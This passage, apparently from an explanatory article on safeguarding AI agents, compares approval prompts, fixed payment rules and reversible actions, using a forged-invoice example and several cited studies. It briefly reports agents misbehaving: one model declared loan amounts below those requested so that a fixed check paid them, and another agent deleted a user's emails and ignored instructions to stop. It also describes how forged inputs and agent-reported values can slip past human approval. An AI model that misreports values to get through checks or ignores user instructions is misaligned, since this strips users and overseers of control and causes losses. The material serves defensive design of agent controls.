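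Turan then simulated a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 requests and gets steadily less reliable after that. When the system asked about every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it asked about 64% of actions. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, which Turan did not test on people. If the assumption is roughly right, Yan's experiment was too short to show the main drawback of asking for approval of every action, because this reviewer would still be perfect after 18 prompts.

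Neither model handles manipulated proposals well. An agent's past mistakes are little help in predicting when an outsider will interfere. Zhou and colleagues also assume that users can tell a correct result from an incorrect one, but Nadia could not tell whether the account number was correct.

### What a rule does with a forged invoice

Suppose Nadia wants her assistant to pay small bills without asking her. The table compares four rules she might set. The forged invoices show the fraudster's account number, and the genuine one shows Halder's.

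| Rule | Forged, €18,400 | Forged, €150 | Genuine, €150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay any supplier invoice | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Pay up to €200, otherwise ask | Asks | Pays | Pays |
| Pay up to €200 to accounts in the supplier record, otherwise ask | Asks | Asks | Pays |
| Same, but never pay an account outside the record | Blocks | Blocks | Pays |

The first rule removes the approval step. The second limits each loss, but it lets small forgeries through, and a fraudster who guesses the limit can stay below it.

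The third rule compares the account with a record that the fraudster can't change. The account ending in 7731 is not in that record, so the payment will not go through automatically, however convincing the invoice is. But the rule then requires Nadia's approval, and she may approve the payment as before unless the prompt shows that the account is not in the record.

The fourth rule does not depend on her answer. If Halder really changes banks, she has to update the record herself before the assistant can pay.

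For the last two rules to work, the payment software has to match the account number rather than the supplier's name, and the assistant must not be able to edit the record. The software also has to read the amount and the account from the payment itself. *Janus* (2026) shows what happens when a rule relies on what the agent reports. Its fixed check refused every loan that a model declared to be above the permitted limit, including loans approved by a simulated reviewer who always said yes. But it paid several other loans because the model had declared less than the amount requested.

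A rule also has to run outside the model. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting her emails and did not stop when she told it to. In 56 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the agent had failed to follow an instruction. In 28 of those, the software had dropped the instruction from the model's working text when shortening a long session.

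Rules for broad categories have another weakness, because software must first decide which category a tool belongs to. Yan's experiment used categories fixed by hand. In a separate test where a language model classified the tools, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered and stopped 4% that it shouldn't have. A rule that specifies an account number and an amount doesn't depend on this classification.

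Even the narrowest rule could allow some harm. Someone could manipulate the assistant into paying genuine suppliers for things Nadia never ordered, at up to 200 euros a time. Twenty payments of 200 euros would cost her 4,000 euros, but a monthly limit of 1,000 euros on automatic payments would stop them after five. She would also have a fair chance of getting the money back, since she knows the suppliers.

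Such limits can remove most of the approval prompts. If Nadia makes 60 payments a month and 45 are small payments to known accounts that together stay within the limit, the assistant asks her to approve at most 15.

### Actions that can be undone

Approval prompts are also less necessary for actions that the user can reverse. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. Fixed rules then block the dangerous actions and allow the low-risk ones, and a person reviews the rest. Categories that are too coarse block safe actions, and very fine ones are hard to maintain.

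Software can also make more actions reversible. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent can delete or overwrite files without asking, because the originals stay in place. After each command, the agent receives a list of what changed and can restore an earlier state if something looks wrong. The user reviews the remaining changes once, at the end.

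In 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes seemed to fit the task and the agents kept them, so only the user's final review could catch them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as agents without it and needed fewer decisions from users.

For everyday assistants, Yan suggests giving the user a short countdown to cancel a reversible action, or a way to undo it afterwards. With either, the user wouldn't have to click to approve every harmless action. But doing nothing would then count as approval, as it did for the people who watched recordings of Operator.

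Undoing damage also depends on somebody noticing it. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues knew when users found out, 10% of users noticed only later and 8% remained unaware. Many of the unaware users had passwords or other secrets leaked, and nobody can undo a leak. YoloFS therefore still requires the user's approval before an agent reads a sensitive file such as a login key. The user can refuse once or block the file permanently, and the block applies whichever command the agent uses.
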